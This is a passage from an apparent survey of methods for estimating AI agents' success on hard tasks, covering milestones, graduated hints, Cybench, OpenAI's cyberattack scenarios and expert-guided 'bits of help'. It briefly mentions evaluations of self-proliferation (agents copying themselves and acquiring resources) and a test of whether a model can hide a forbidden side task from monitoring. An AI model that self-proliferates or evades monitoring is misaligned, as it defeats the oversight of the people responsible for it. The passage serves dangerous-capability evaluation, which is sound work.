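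The difference appears only after the first bug. The table gives results for three of the models on chains of three bugs.

| Model | Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Correct | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Its own | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
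| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Correct | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Its own | 44.7% | 24.7% | 15.1% |

Later bugs were therefore no harder in themselves. In the simplest configuration, 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs involved bugs that the same model had fixed from a clean start. When Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to a particular file, the earlier fix was usually incomplete. In one case, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two mentioned in the bug report. A later test then failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. Letting agents keep their conversation history from one bug to the next hardly helped, which suggests the problem was mostly in the code.

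The milestone method overestimates success if the agent fixes later bugs more often from a clean start than after fixing the earlier ones itself. The fall from 58.9% to 36.5% doesn't measure the size of any such overestimate, because many of the extra failures came after the agent had already failed an earlier bug, and the method counts such a run as a failure anyway.

Success on whole chains is a better guide. From clean starts, the models fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains on average, which is in effect the milestone method's prediction. When they built on their own earlier work, they fixed every bug in 17.0%, so the prediction was too high by less than a fifth. With a summarised conversation history, GPT-5.5 completed slightly more chains on its own work than from clean starts (25% against 23%), though a difference of two chains out of 100 could easily be luck. An agent that has just passed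 the tests for one bug has usually left the code in decent shape for the next. But the chains are short, and small losses at each step could add up over a longer task.

### Measuring the gap between prediction and result

The *horizon residual*, which Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Benchmarking the Residual*, puts errors in either direction on one scale. It is the natural logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the observed one:

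Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In their example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when tested separately. The predicted success rate for the full task is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so a rate well below 80% doesn't by itself show that long tasks cause special difficulties. But if the agent completes all four repairs in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, and the prediction was about four times the observed rate. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative one means the agent did better than predicted. The freon task had a predicted rate of 56% and an observed rate of 91%, so its residual is −0.49. The residual for the whole chains in ChainSWE is 0.16.

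If the evaluator also records milestones in full runs, the residual is the sum of one term per step, ln(*q*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the success rate on step *i* among full runs that reached it. In the repair example, the terms might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third repair has the largest shortfall, though an earlier error by the agent may have caused it.

The estimate needs a fair amount of data. With *m*ᵢ tests of step *i* and *m*₀ full runs, and ignoring any correlation between them, its variance is approximately

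(1 − *q*₁)/(*m*₁*q*₁) + … + (1 − *q*ₙ)/(*m*ₙ*q*ₙ) + (1 − P_observed)/(*m*₀P_observed)

With 100 tests of each repair and 100 full runs, the standard error is 0.32, so a residual of 1.41 is clearly above zero. With ten of each, the standard error is 1.0, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. If no full run succeeds, the evaluator can't calculate the residual. The evaluator can therefore test the milestone method on tasks that agents sometimes finish, but not on the unsolved tasks that evaluators want it for.

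Evaluators also have to multiply within each task before they average across tasks. Suppose an agent passes each of the two steps in one task 90% of the time, and each of the two steps in another task 10% of the time. Multiplying first gives success rates of 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging first gives 50% for each step, and the product is only 25%. The gap comes from the order of the calculation, not from how the agent behaves in long runs.

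Peng and colleagues warn that two acceptable ways of preparing the starts can give residuals of opposite sign. In the agent script task, the residual relative to the observed 1% is 1.5 for the human-written start and −2.3 for the model-made ones. They recommend choosing several reasonable methods in advance and drawing a conclusion about the direction of the error only if all agree.

The direction can also differ between models on the same tasks. *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 57 tasks in which a program has to reconstruct an image from indirect measurements, as a medical scanner does. It tested the program's three main parts separately and also had each model write the whole program. The last column below applies the same logarithm to the results.

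| Model | All parts passed separately | Whole task succeeded | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.3% | 7.0% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8% | 14.0% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.8% | 10.5% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 19.3% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.8% | 29.8% | −0.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 7.0% | −1.39 |
| GLM-5 | 1.8% | 12.3% | −1.95 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did equally well when tested on each part separately, but Claude completed twice as many whole tasks. In 11 of the 17 whole tasks it completed, Claude had failed the separate test for at least one part.

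These were imperfect tests of the milestone method. The separate tests gave models a correct plan, which made them easier than writing the whole program and so pushed the prediction up. But they also required a close numerical match with the reference solution, while the final image only had to be almost as good as the reference image, and this stricter standard pushed the prediction down. The counts are also small, since 1.8% is a single task. Even so, Chen and colleagues' results make it hard to believe that an evaluator could measure the bias on one model and use it to correct the estimate for another.

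### When to trust the product

The product is most reliable when every solution must pass through the same states, as when an agent has to open the fridge before it can take out the egg. The prepared starts should also resemble what the agent would have produced, including its transcript and remaining time. If each step is tested with the full time limit for the task, the agent gets more total time than in a real run, and the product will tend to be too high.

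In one common case, the starts are model-made and keep the agent's full transcript. The product then estimates the chance of finishing by the chosen route. Other routes can only add to that chance, so the true success rate is at least as high as the product, apart from sampling error. That error can be large when few runs pass a step.

Human-written starts come with no such guarantee. Clean work and revealed information raise the product, while overlooked routes, hidden common causes and unfamiliar code lower it. The product could therefore be too high or too low, unless the evaluator has good reason to think one set of effects is negligible.

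This is a serious weakness for safety decisions, which usually need an upper limit on the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent passes two steps of a dangerous task 90% and 50% of the time and fails the last step in all 100 tests. By the earlier calculation for straight failures, its success rate is at most about 3% on the last step, and so at most about 1.3% on the whole task. That limit holds only if the agent does no better on the last step in a real run than from the prepared start, and if it can't avoid the step. In the weather station task, an agent that never finds the clock error could still finish by copying the annual report, and running more tests at the clock step wouldn't reveal that.

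## Giving hints until the task is solved

Instead of doing part of the agent's work, as with a prepared start, an evaluator can give hints and measure how much the agent needs to know before it can finish. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write hints in order of how much they reveal.
2. Run the agent with no hints, then with the first hint, then with the first two, and so on.
3. Record the first level at which the agent completes the task.

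For the clock error in the weather station task, the hints might be:

- Level 1: check the dates before adding anything up.
- Level 2: compare the dates with the station's logbook.
- Level 3: the station's clock was wrong from April onwards.
- Level 4: from April onwards, the clock was nine days fast.

An agent that finishes with a level 1 hint probably only needed a reminder to check its data, while one that needs a level 4 hint can apply a correction but can't work out the correction itself.

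Psychologists used this procedure on children long before anyone used it on AI. In *graduated prompting*, which Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed in the 1980s, a child who gets stuck receives increasingly specific hints in a fixed order, and the examiner counts how many the child needs. An evaluator can test a language model many times at each hint level because the model, unlike a child, can start each run with no memory of earlier hints.

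An agent may seem to need fewer hints only because it had more attempts at each hint level. Suppose an agent's success rate is 2% without hints, 10% with one hint, 40% with two and 90% with three. With one run at each level, there is a 12% chance that it succeeds with at most one hint. With ten runs at each level, the chance is 72%. It is better to choose a success rate in advance, such as 50%, and record the smallest number of hints with which the agent reaches it.

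The evaluator can also add hints during a single run whenever the agent gets stuck. This costs less and is closer to how people help each other, but it gives the agent both more time and more information. The agent may also have settled on a wrong idea before it gets a useful hint.

The levels only rank the hints within a task. Level 3 may reveal far more than level 2, and level 2 of one task may reveal more than level 4 of another, so averages across tasks mean little. Measuring help in bits is an attempt to solve this.

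### Guiding questions in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) tested guidance on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from four competitions. In each puzzle, the agent must find a secret string of text, called the flag, by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or decoding a file. The fastest human team on each puzzle took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours to solve it.

In guided runs, the agent gets a series of questions that lead it through the solution. One puzzle, about a login page with one-time passwords, has five questions. The agent must name the file that contains the account credentials, then the file that contains a certain weakness, then answer two questions about details of the weakness, and finally give the flag. It has one chance to answer each question and moves on even if its answer is wrong.

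Zhang and colleagues report three scores:

- *Unguided performance* is 1 if the agent finds the flag without the questions and 0 otherwise.
- *Subtask-guided performance* is 1 if the agent finds the flag at the end of the questions and 0 otherwise.
- *Subtask performance* is the share of the questions that the agent answers correctly, including the one about the flag.

In one run on the password puzzle, GPT-4o got only the second question wrong. Its subtask-guided score was 1 and its subtask score was 4/5. The table gives the 2024 results for all eight models, with one attempt at each puzzle.

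| Model | Flags found without guidance | Flags found with guidance | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
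| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest subtask score, but it found only four of the 40 flags, whether or not it had guidance. Llama 3.1 405B answered less than half as many subtask questions correctly but found six flags with guidance. Answering questions about a solution therefore seems to be a different skill from completing it.

Guidance helped surprisingly little. The eight models together found 31 flags without it and 35 with it, out of 320 attempts in each mode. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found one fewer with guidance than without. The most striking success with guidance was GPT-4o's solution to a puzzle that had taken the first human team 52 minutes. Without guidance, no model solved a puzzle that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

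The two modes also had different step limits, which makes them hard to compare. An unguided agent had 15 steps for the whole puzzle, while a guided agent had five steps for each question. On a puzzle with five questions, the guided agent had up to 25 steps in total, but only five to find the flag. Its memory held the initial prompt and the last three steps, so it could lose details of its earlier work. An agent that had learned the right plan might have had too few steps left to carry it out.

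In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each puzzle and counted the best one. They tried four versions of the agent software with each model. Guidance increased the number of flags found in six of the eight combinations and made no difference in the other two. With software that gave Claude fuller control of the terminal, guidance raised its success rate from 20% to 27.5%, and it solved a puzzle that had taken people just over two hours. So its slight loss in the first experiment was probably due to chance.

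Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July 2026, models had saturated most of OpenAI's original collection of competition puzzles. OpenAI had replaced it with 63 puzzles that an earlier model rarely solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on those. In September, OpenAI retired the replacement too. Cybench's puzzles are of the same kind, so the best current models could probably solve most of them without guidance.

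### Hints made from reference solutions

Writing hints by hand for every task is slow. Zhou and colleagues, who gave reference solutions to model graders, also used those solutions to generate hints automatically. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a human-written, step-by-step solution and asked for three hints that each made sense alone and did not reveal the final answer.

They tried this on mathematics problems that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro both solved less than 10% of the time, and on 448 graduate-level science questions. Models answered every problem eight times at each level of help. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from almost 0% without hints to about 80% with all three hints. Two models were easiest to tell apart with one or two hints, because their scores were too close without hints and close again with all three.

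The Rasch model shows why this happens. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 6, each hint lowers the difficulty by 2, and two agents have abilities of 1 and 2.

| Hints | Difficulty | Success rate, ability 1 | Success rate, ability 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 4 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 2 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 3 | 0 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
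| 4 | −2 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 1,500 runs of each agent without hints, but only about 65 with two hints.

This calculation assumes that a hint makes the task easier for both agents by the same amount, so the better agent stays ahead at every level. Zhou and colleagues found that hints can change how real models rank. Without hints, GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro. But it gained less from each hint, and eventually even the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash beat it by more than 30 percentage points.

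This is partly because Zhou and colleagues had picked mathematics problems that the two Gemini models failed, which gave GPT-4o an advantage without hints. But the order also changed on 148 olympiad-level problems that they hadn't chosen in this way. Each of eight models was compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also judged which solution was better. An older version of GPT-4 won 51.0% of its comparisons without hints and 37.5% when both models had three hints, which moved it from second place to seventh. Claude 3 Opus rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have favored its own answers, but that alone wouldn't explain why some models rose and others fell.

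A ranking of models that were each given two hints therefore partly measures how well they use advice. An evaluator who wants to know which model is most likely to solve the problems alone may rank them in the wrong order by choosing the level of help that separates them most clearly.

### Removing hints and adding longer ones

Current models still benefit from hints on some problems. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects riddles, ciphers and logic problems from a website where people set puzzles for each other. About a fifth of the puzzles come with hints from the people who set them. The researchers ran two models on a test set of 255 puzzles, 40 of which had hints, both with and without the hints.

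GPT-6.1 Sol solved 78.5% of the puzzles that never had hints and 55.3% of those that did, with the hints shown. This comparison could make hints look harmful, because puzzle authors may add them mainly when nobody is finding the answer. Testing the same puzzles with and without their hints avoids this problem. When the hints were removed, GPT-6.1 Sol's solve rate fell from 55.3% to 44.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 50.0% to 35.0%.

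These are net losses of only four puzzles for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for Claude Opus 5.5. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's net loss and five of Claude's six puzzles came from puzzles with at least two hints, where the models' scores fell by 23.5 and 26.3 percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the unhinted puzzles with identical prompts, about one result in ten changed. At that rate, about four results on hinted puzzles would change by chance, some for the better and some for the worse. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss could therefore be due to chance, but Claude's is harder to explain that way.

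Longer hints don't always work better than shorter ones. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, wanted to train models to reason more briefly, and to do so they looked for the smallest hint that works. They took one model's long reasoning on a competition mathematics problem and cut it into sections, roughly wherever the model stopped to check itself. A second model, which normally answers without such long reasoning, received the first section, then the first two, and so on. If *N* is the number of sections, the smallest effective hint is

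*K*\* = the smallest *k* from 0 to *N* at which the second model answers correctly after reading the first *k* sections

The second model needed no hint on 36–50% of problems, depending on the competition. On only 25–32% of problems, it kept succeeding once the hint had enough sections. On the other 68–75%, it succeeded with some hints but failed with longer ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that a few decisive sections matter more than the hint's total length, and that extra sections can distract the model.

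This is plausible, because the sections contain another model's detours and doubts along with its good ideas. But the results would be irregular even if extra help never did any harm. A model with a 70% chance of success at each of five levels succeeds at all five only 17% of the time. By contrast, the hints in Zhou and colleagues' experiment came from correct human solutions, and average scores rose with every hint.

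An evaluator still shouldn't skip levels to save money, because an agent that fails at level 3 might succeed at level 2. The evaluator should also distinguish an agent that needs the longest hint from one that fails even with it. Fan and colleagues set *K*\* to *N* in both cases, which suits their training method but would hide this difference in an evaluation.

### OpenAI's cyber tests with and without help

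OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini reports tests in which an agent must carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, with one of three fixed amounts of help. One scenario imitates a small online retailer, and the other is smaller and easier. In the unaided setting, the agent gets the goal and an access key. In the second setting it also gets a rough plan, and in the third, part of the code for a solution.

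No model solved either scenario unaided or when given the plan. When given the code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably, while the older models o1 and o3-mini solved only the easier one.

OpenAI also recorded which milestones the models reached. In the retailer scenario, the models made little progress without hints. With the plan, o3 and o4-mini went much further but stopped at one step, and the code got them past it. The comparison therefore showed both that the models didn't know which steps to take and that they couldn't carry out one of those steps even when told. OpenAI called the milestone counts a rough measure because it couldn't reliably detect some necessary steps from its records of the runs.

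In August 2025, OpenAI expanded the test to five scenarios for GPT-5. It dropped the setting with code because the code made the task too easy, but kept the setting with the plan. With the plan, gpt-5-thinking-mini became the first model to solve the retailer scenario. Without help, it solved only the small scenario from April, in two of 30 runs. The related model gpt-5-thinking solved two scenarios with the plan and none without help. The difference without help, two successes in 30 runs against none, could easily be luck, so the results with the plan were better evidence that the two models differed.

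However, OpenAI measured the two settings differently. It reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts for unaided runs, but the chance of success in a single attempt for runs with the plan. If a model succeeded in 5% of unaided runs and 30% of runs with the plan, the published figures would be 46% and 30%, and the plan would appear to have done harm.

By March 2026, all four models listed in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking had passed both of the original scenarios, which required at least one success in 16 runs. The card didn't describe any setting with hints. Over 11 months, the best models had gone from needing partial code on the retailer scenario, to needing only a plan, to needing no help.

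We would expect that order from almost any improving model, so it is weak evidence that hints can predict success. The results with the plan also didn't distinguish the scenarios that models would soon solve from the rest. In August 2025, OpenAI mentioned no success by either GPT-5 model on one of the five scenarios, even with the plan. All four models in the March 2026 list passed that scenario and the other four.

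OpenAI seems to have stopped varying the amount of help it gives models in tests of cyber capabilities. Its July and September 2026 system cards don't compare cyber results with and without hints. One benchmark it uses can be run with or without a description of the flaw to exploit, and OpenAI withheld the description. In some other tests, it always describes the flaw. OpenAI also had experts supervise GPT-6 Astra's long attempts to break into real software, but forbade them to give the model ideas because it wanted to test autonomous work. It still varies guidance when testing whether Astra can hide a forbidden side task from monitoring. One version of that test gives step-by-step instructions, and the other gives only the objective.

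Removing hints makes sense for scenarios that models can solve alone. But in March 2026, two of the 15 scenarios were still unsolved by any model that had attempted them, and OpenAI reported only that the models had failed. Giving the models a plan might have shown whether any of them was close to a solution.

### What a hint removes and what it leaves

To complete a hard task, an agent often has to find an idea and then carry it out. If one idea is necessary, the chance of success is

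P(success unaided) = P(finds the idea) × P(carries it out, given the idea)

A hint that reveals the idea removes the first factor, so the evaluator measures only the second. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time with the hint might succeed 50% of the time without it, or never. In the weather station task, almost any agent can subtract nine days from a date, so success at level 4 is weak evidence that it would have noticed the error without the hint.

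Sometimes carrying out a solution is harder than finding it. The first human team to solve the most difficult Cybench puzzle took almost 25 hours. Zhang and colleagues gave models guidance that included one of the necessary techniques, but none could complete the attack. The solution needed several ideas, so the models may also have been missing another one.

The purpose of the test determines whether finding the idea or carrying it out matters more. In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that its models didn't pose a high risk of carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, because they needed the code. That was reasonable for autonomous attacks, but if the concern is a model working with a skilled person who already has a plan, giving the model the plan tests this more directly than an unaided run.

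Hints can also give away more than the evaluator intended. In Cybench's password puzzle, the third question names the file that the second question asks for. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and could then read the answer in the third. This is a legitimate way to help it find the flag, but its later answers aren't evidence that it could have found the file itself. The puzzle also predates GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the questions, though new, might have helped it recall a published solution.

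A hint can leave very little work even if it doesn't contain the final answer. For example, three hints that together cover a whole mathematical solution may leave only some algebra. The rise to about 80% accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence that the models were close to solving the problems alone. An evaluator can look for leaks by giving a model the hints without the problem. If the model finds the answer, the hints contain it. The evaluator can also give both the problem and the hints to a much weaker model. If that model finds the answer, the hints probably leave too little work to test the stronger models.

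Finally, hints from a reference solution favor the route that solution takes. Suppose an agent in the weather task has found the typed annual report and is about to copy the correct totals from it. A hint about the clock may send it back to the raw readings, where it can make new mistakes. More generally, hints may help an agent much more if its approach happens to resemble the reference solution than if it follows a different valid route. This could partly explain why models changed places in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

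The evaluator can write a separate series of hints for each known route to a solution. Or an expert can watch the run and choose hints that fit what the agent is doing, though this makes it harder to give two agents the same amount of help. For an open research problem, experts can only suggest approaches, and the agent may fail because the suggested approach was wrong.

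## Measuring expert help in bits

The Google DeepMind researchers who introduced the milestone method also tried to measure help on a scale that works across tasks, which counts of hints don't provide. In their *expert best-of-N* method, the expert never tells the agent anything and only chooses among actions that the model itself proposes. They meant it for steps that an agent fails every time, even from a prepared start. Each step of the run goes as follows:

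1. The model proposes several continuations, each a possible next message from the agent. Højmark and colleagues used 16 when they tested the method.
2. The evaluator removes duplicates and sorts the rest by the probability the model gives them, with the most probable first.
3. The expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress.
4. The agent continues from there.

The evaluator then measures the expert's choices in bits. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions can identify one of eight equally likely options, so naming that option takes three bits. In general, naming an option of probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so less likely choices carry more information.

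Picking proposal *i* from the list counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help. This is the correct number of bits if the expert picks proposal *i* with probability 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Højmark and colleagues give three reasons for this choice: the probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list, picks further down count as more bits, and the probability doesn't shrink too quickly. If it halved with each place on the list, the sixteenth proposal would count as 16 bits instead of 8.1.

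The estimated success rate is 2 to the power of minus the total number of bits. Suppose that in the weather station task the expert takes the model's first proposal for finding the readings, its third for decoding them and its second for checking the dates. The total is 1 + 3.585 + 2.585 = 7.17 bits, and 2^(−7.17) is about 0.7%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer, 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144.

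### A bit for every trivial step

Even a correct first proposal counts as one bit, so every step at least halves the estimated success rate, however easy the step is. In the simplest of the ten tasks that Højmark and colleagues used, the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on for eight steps. If the first proposal is right every time, the total is eight bits and the estimate is 1/256, or 0.4%. The agent finished 96% of its full runs.

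The estimate also depends on how an agent divides its work into messages. An agent that does a job in four long messages needs at least four bits, and one that does it in eight short messages needs at least eight. That would make the second agent look at least 16 times less likely to succeed if the expert always took the first proposal.

Højmark and colleagues argue that no conversion from bits to success rates can correct for this. Suppose an easy task has a success rate of 90% and requires 2 bits of expert help, while a hard one has a success rate of 1% and requires 12. Adding ten trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of the easy task would hardly change its success rate but would raise its total to 12 bits. Any formula based only on bits would then give both tasks the same success rate, even though the real rates are about 90% and 1%.

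Assigning different probabilities to the positions would help a little. If the first proposal had a probability of 99%, it would count as only 0.014 bits, and the evaluator would have to add about 700 trivial steps to reach the same contradiction. But every other proposal would then count as at least 6.6 bits, even on a step where the model's second idea is nearly as good as its first. The underlying problem is that the position of the first useful proposal is a poor indicator of how many of the model's proposals are useful. Removing duplicates makes this worse, because a useful command that the model proposed 15 times out of 16 then appears only once.

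### Importance sampling with the wrong weights

Højmark and colleagues also describe the method as a form of *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events by making them happen more often and then correcting for the change. For example, to estimate how often a fair die rolls several sixes in a row, one can roll a loaded die that shows a six half the time. Each six is three times as likely as it would be with a fair die, so it gets a weight of one third. In general, an outcome's weight is its true probability divided by its probability under the loaded process.

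Here the expert's choices bias the sampling. On a step where almost every proposal makes progress, the expert barely changes the chance of progress, so the correct weight is close to 1. But expert best-of-N gives the step a weight of at most 1/2.

The weights can also be too high. With 16 proposals, the last one counts as 8.1 bits, so the method gives every step that the agent passes a weight of at least 1/272. If only one in 10,000 of the model's proposals would make progress and one appears among the 16 by chance, the estimate for that step is at least 37 times too high. An evaluator therefore can't treat the result as a safe lower limit.

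Højmark and colleagues averaged three expert-guided runs per task to estimate how often unaided runs would reach the right final answer. All ten estimates were lower than the actual share in 100 unaided runs. The last column of the table shows the replacement they tried.

| Task | Full runs | Expert best-of-N | Expert completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
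| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

Expert best-of-N doesn't even rank the tasks usefully, since it puts the freon task, which the agent nearly always finished, below the agent script task, which the agent nearly always failed. The researchers left failed expert-guided runs out of the average because a success rate of zero would correspond to an infinite number of bits. Leaving them out can only have raised the estimates.

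### Counting the useful proposals

The *expert completion ratio* counts useful proposals instead of assigning bits to each kind of help. The model again makes several proposals at each step, but the evaluator keeps the duplicates. The expert counts how many proposals make progress, then picks the best one to continue from. The evaluator uses the share of useful proposals as the success rate for that step and multiplies the shares, as in the milestone method. If 9, 3 and 5 out of ten proposals are useful on three steps, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%. A trivial step on which all ten are useful leaves the estimate practically unchanged, which removes the worst flaw of expert best-of-N.

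With ten proposals per step and three runs per task, the expert completion ratio was off from the observed rate by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 55 for expert best-of-N. But eight of the ten estimates were still too low, and the one for the freon task was far too low. The milestone estimates for the same tasks were off by an average of 14 points, though they used 100 tests of every step. The main advantage of the expert completion ratio is therefore that it doesn't need milestones.

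It rests on two assumptions that the experiment didn't test separately. The first is that a proposal the expert rejects would never have led to success. This makes estimates too low, because agents often recover from a bad step and will probably get better at doing so.

The second is that all the useful proposals lead to equally good positions. Suppose five out of ten proposals make progress. The agent goes on to finish 80% of the time after one of them and 10% of the time after each of the other four. The true success rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 12%. An expert who continues from the best proposal would estimate it as 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger on a given task.

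Ten proposals are also too few for steps that the model rarely proposes. If 1% of its proposals are useful, there is about a 90% chance that all ten will fail, and the run then ends and counts as zero. Otherwise, the estimated share for the step is at least 10%. These errors would average out over many runs, but not over three. The researchers had mostly tested tasks with high success rates and hoped to try rarer ones. Their later paper doesn't include the expert completion ratio and instead recommends adapting established techniques for rare events.

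### The probability of a whole reference solution

If none of the model's proposals is useful, the expert has nothing to pick. As a last resort, the DeepMind researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce a human-written reference solution exactly. The evaluator feeds the solution to the model piece by piece, including any reasoning and the output of each command. The evaluator records the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) it would have had to write, then multiplies these probabilities.

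The product is a lower limit on the success rate, because the reference solution is only one of many ways to succeed. Suppose a solution to the weather station task is 300 tokens long and the model gives each token a 90% probability. The product is 0.9^300, or about 1 in 50 trillion. Yet the model might write a working program almost every time, using different variable names or ordering the steps differently. The product could be just as small for a model that almost always fails, so it doesn't provide the upper limit an evaluator needs for a dangerous task.

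Google reported bits of help in *Gemma 2* (2024), its report on a family of small open models. The tests included ten tasks related to self-proliferation, meaning an agent's ability to copy itself to other machines and acquire the resources to keep running. No model completed any of them.

| Model | Tasks completed | Milestones reached | Expert bits needed for all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
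| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

The bits distinguish three models that all scored zero, and rank them in the same order as the milestones do. But the totals are implausible as probabilities, since 11,046 bits corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 10^3325. They are also too large to come mainly from expert picks. The most bits any pick can add is 8.1, for the sixteenth proposal, so a task would need about 140 such picks to reach 1,100 bits. Most of the bits probably come from the probabilities of reference solutions. If so, they partly measure how closely a model's writing style matches that of the reference solutions.

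A similar calculation could put a price on written hints. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, wanted to know how much of a text comes from the person who wrote the prompt. They calculate how many bits the text takes without the prompt, *I*(*y*), and with it, *I*(*y*|*x*). The human share is

φ = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)] / *I*(*y*)

If a text takes 400 bits to encode without the prompt and 100 with it, the person contributed 300 bits, or 75%. The measure matched human judgments on about 96% of 1,500 pairs of texts, though Xie and colleagues tested only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

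An evaluator could apply the same subtraction to a reference solution with and without a hint, which would make hints from different tasks comparable. This measure has the same weakness as before, because a hint that mentions the reference solution's variable names could save many bits without making success any more likely.

### Reaching behaviour too rare to sample

Expert choices are more useful for exploring what a model can do than for calculating a probability. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step one in ten of the model's proposals makes progress. If the agent can't recover from a bad proposal, it finishes one run in ten billion unaided. If an expert picks from 16 proposals at each step, it finishes about 13% of runs. The evaluator can then see how the model handles the last steps in a situation that its own earlier actions created. Unlike a prepared start or a written hint,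 this method adds nothing that the model couldn't have produced itself.

However, this takes a lot of work from the expert, since a run of 30 messages with 16 proposals each can require reading up to 480 proposals. Different experts will also choose differently, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Above all, the expert has to recognise progress. Someone who doesn't know about the clock in the weather station task would accept the first proposal that adds up the rainfall, and the run would fail. On an open research problem, there may be nobody who can tell which proposal is right.

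*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of rare events without an expert and with correct weights. The method alters a language model's parameters to make a chosen kind of output more common. It then samples from the altered model and weights each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The paper tests this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to alter the model.

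These were short outputs from small models, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters. The estimates also had large errors. On GPT-2, the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for the rarest events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Longer outputs are harder because the weight is a product over all the tokens, so small differences between the two models multiply. The method also needs a smooth signal to guide the altered model towards the event, which may be hard to construct for an unsolved task. Still, it is a much sounder way to estimate rare success than applying a fixed penalty for each pick.

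### Minutes and interventions

Other researchers have measured human help in more familiar units than bits. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 27 website tasks while a person watched. The agent displays its next action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can also take over for any number of steps and then hand control back.

| Who does the task | Success rate | Human interventions per task | Human steps per task |
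|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 1.15 | 4.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | – | 9.93 |

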